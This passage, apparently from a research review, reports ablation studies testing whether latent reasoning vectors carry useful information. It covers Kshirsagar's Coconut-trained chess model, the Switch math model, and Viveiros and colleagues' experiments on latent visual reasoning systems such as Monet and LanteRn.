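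Kshirsagar's chess model is the best evidence that latent vectors can encode almost nothing useful. Kshirsagar trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with Coconut's method until four latent vectors replaced part of its written analysis, then used reinforcement learning to reward legal and strong moves. On 100 test positions, legal moves rose from 48% to 61%, but the model still found the best move only about 9% of the time. The next table shows the percentage of legal moves when Kshirsagar replaced the vectors. These results come from a later run, in which the trained model normally scored 58%.

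| Contents of the four positions | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own vectors | 48 | 58 |
| One fixed vector, averaged over other boards | 48 | 58 |
| Random vectors of the same length | 48 | 60 |
| Nothing (positions removed) | 44 | 57 |
| Padding tokens | 39 | 53 |
| Zeros | 1 | 9 |

The fixed vector contains no information about the current board, but the model played just as many legal moves with it and kept the full ten-point gain from reinforcement learning. Kshirsagar therefore credits the gain to changes in the trained weights rather than to anything the model computes in its latent vectors. The evidence for this is that the gain remained after the replacement, not that the weights changed, because training a model to use its latent vectors would change them too.

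The vectors were nearly identical across boards, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99, both before and after reinforcement learning. An improved version of the logit lens found nothing coherent in them, although it identified the piece about to appear in written analysis 94% of the time. Vectors with a similarity of 0.99 can still differ by about 14% of their length, so a trained probe might find information about the board in the difference. The fixed vector shows that the model doesn't need that information to choose legal moves.

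The model never sees zeros in place of its latent vectors during training, so the collapse with zeros is not evidence that the vectors contain useful information. Kshirsagar also argues that reinforcement learning made the model more robust, because with zeros it kept 16% of its normal legal-move rate, compared with 2% for the earlier version. But it lost 49 legal moves, slightly more than the 47 the earlier version lost. All the results come from a single training run.

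Kshirsagar compares them with Switch, a latent reasoning model for mathematics whose developers found a similar pattern and concluded that its latent steps matter. On problems that Switch had solved using a latent step, accuracy fell from 100% by 66.7 points with zeros, by 19 points without the step, and by 9.5 points with a random vector of normal length. The loss with random vectors does differ from the chess results. But because the test included only problems that the model had already solved, it counts every changed answer as a loss and leaves out any problem that a random vector might have helped to solve.

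### Visual models that bypass their vectors

Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, went further in separating the explanations. They studied LVR, Monet, ILVR and LanteRn, four systems that answer questions about images using latent vectors as imagined intermediate pictures. The systems are trained to produce vectors that match a reference vector made from a real intermediate picture, usually an enlarged part of the original image.

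Researchers replaced the vectors with zeros, random noise or vectors from an unrelated image, or skipped them. For every system on both main benchmarks, at least one of these changes kept accuracy within two percentage points of normal. On a third dataset, replacing the vectors with zeros reduced the accuracy of one version of Monet from 76% to 41%, but skipping them gave 78%, so the drop came from the unusual input rather than from missing information.

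Viveiros and colleagues tested whether replacing the latent vectors has so little effect because the vectors are bad. They supplied the reference vectors, which contain relevant visual information, and accuracy rose by at most four points and usually by one or none. The systems therefore made little use of even good vectors, probably because the same details were already visible in the image.

They checked that explanation by retraining LanteRn on images with the relevant region masked, while the reference vectors still contained it. The retrained model scored 75% with reference vectors but only 59% to 61% with uninformative replacements. The version trained on ordinary images scored 79% with reference vectors and 78% to 80% with the replacements. The model can clearly learn to use latent vectors, but doing so helps little when the image already contains the information.

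A final experiment used a task in which the intermediate picture shows something hard to see in the original. The model had to work out how one Tetris-like shape had been rotated, apply the same rotation to another, and choose the result from four options. It scored 86% with reference vectors and 25%, which is chance, with zeros. But it scored only 33% with its own vectors, about the same as a model trained with placeholders (34%).

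Here the model could use good vectors but could not produce them. Its own vectors had an average similarity of 0.98 to one another, and matching them to the reference vectors by similarity worked no better than chance. If Viveiros and colleagues had run only the test of replacing the model's own vectors, accuracy would have fallen by just a few points, and this model would have looked much like the ones that did not use their vectors.
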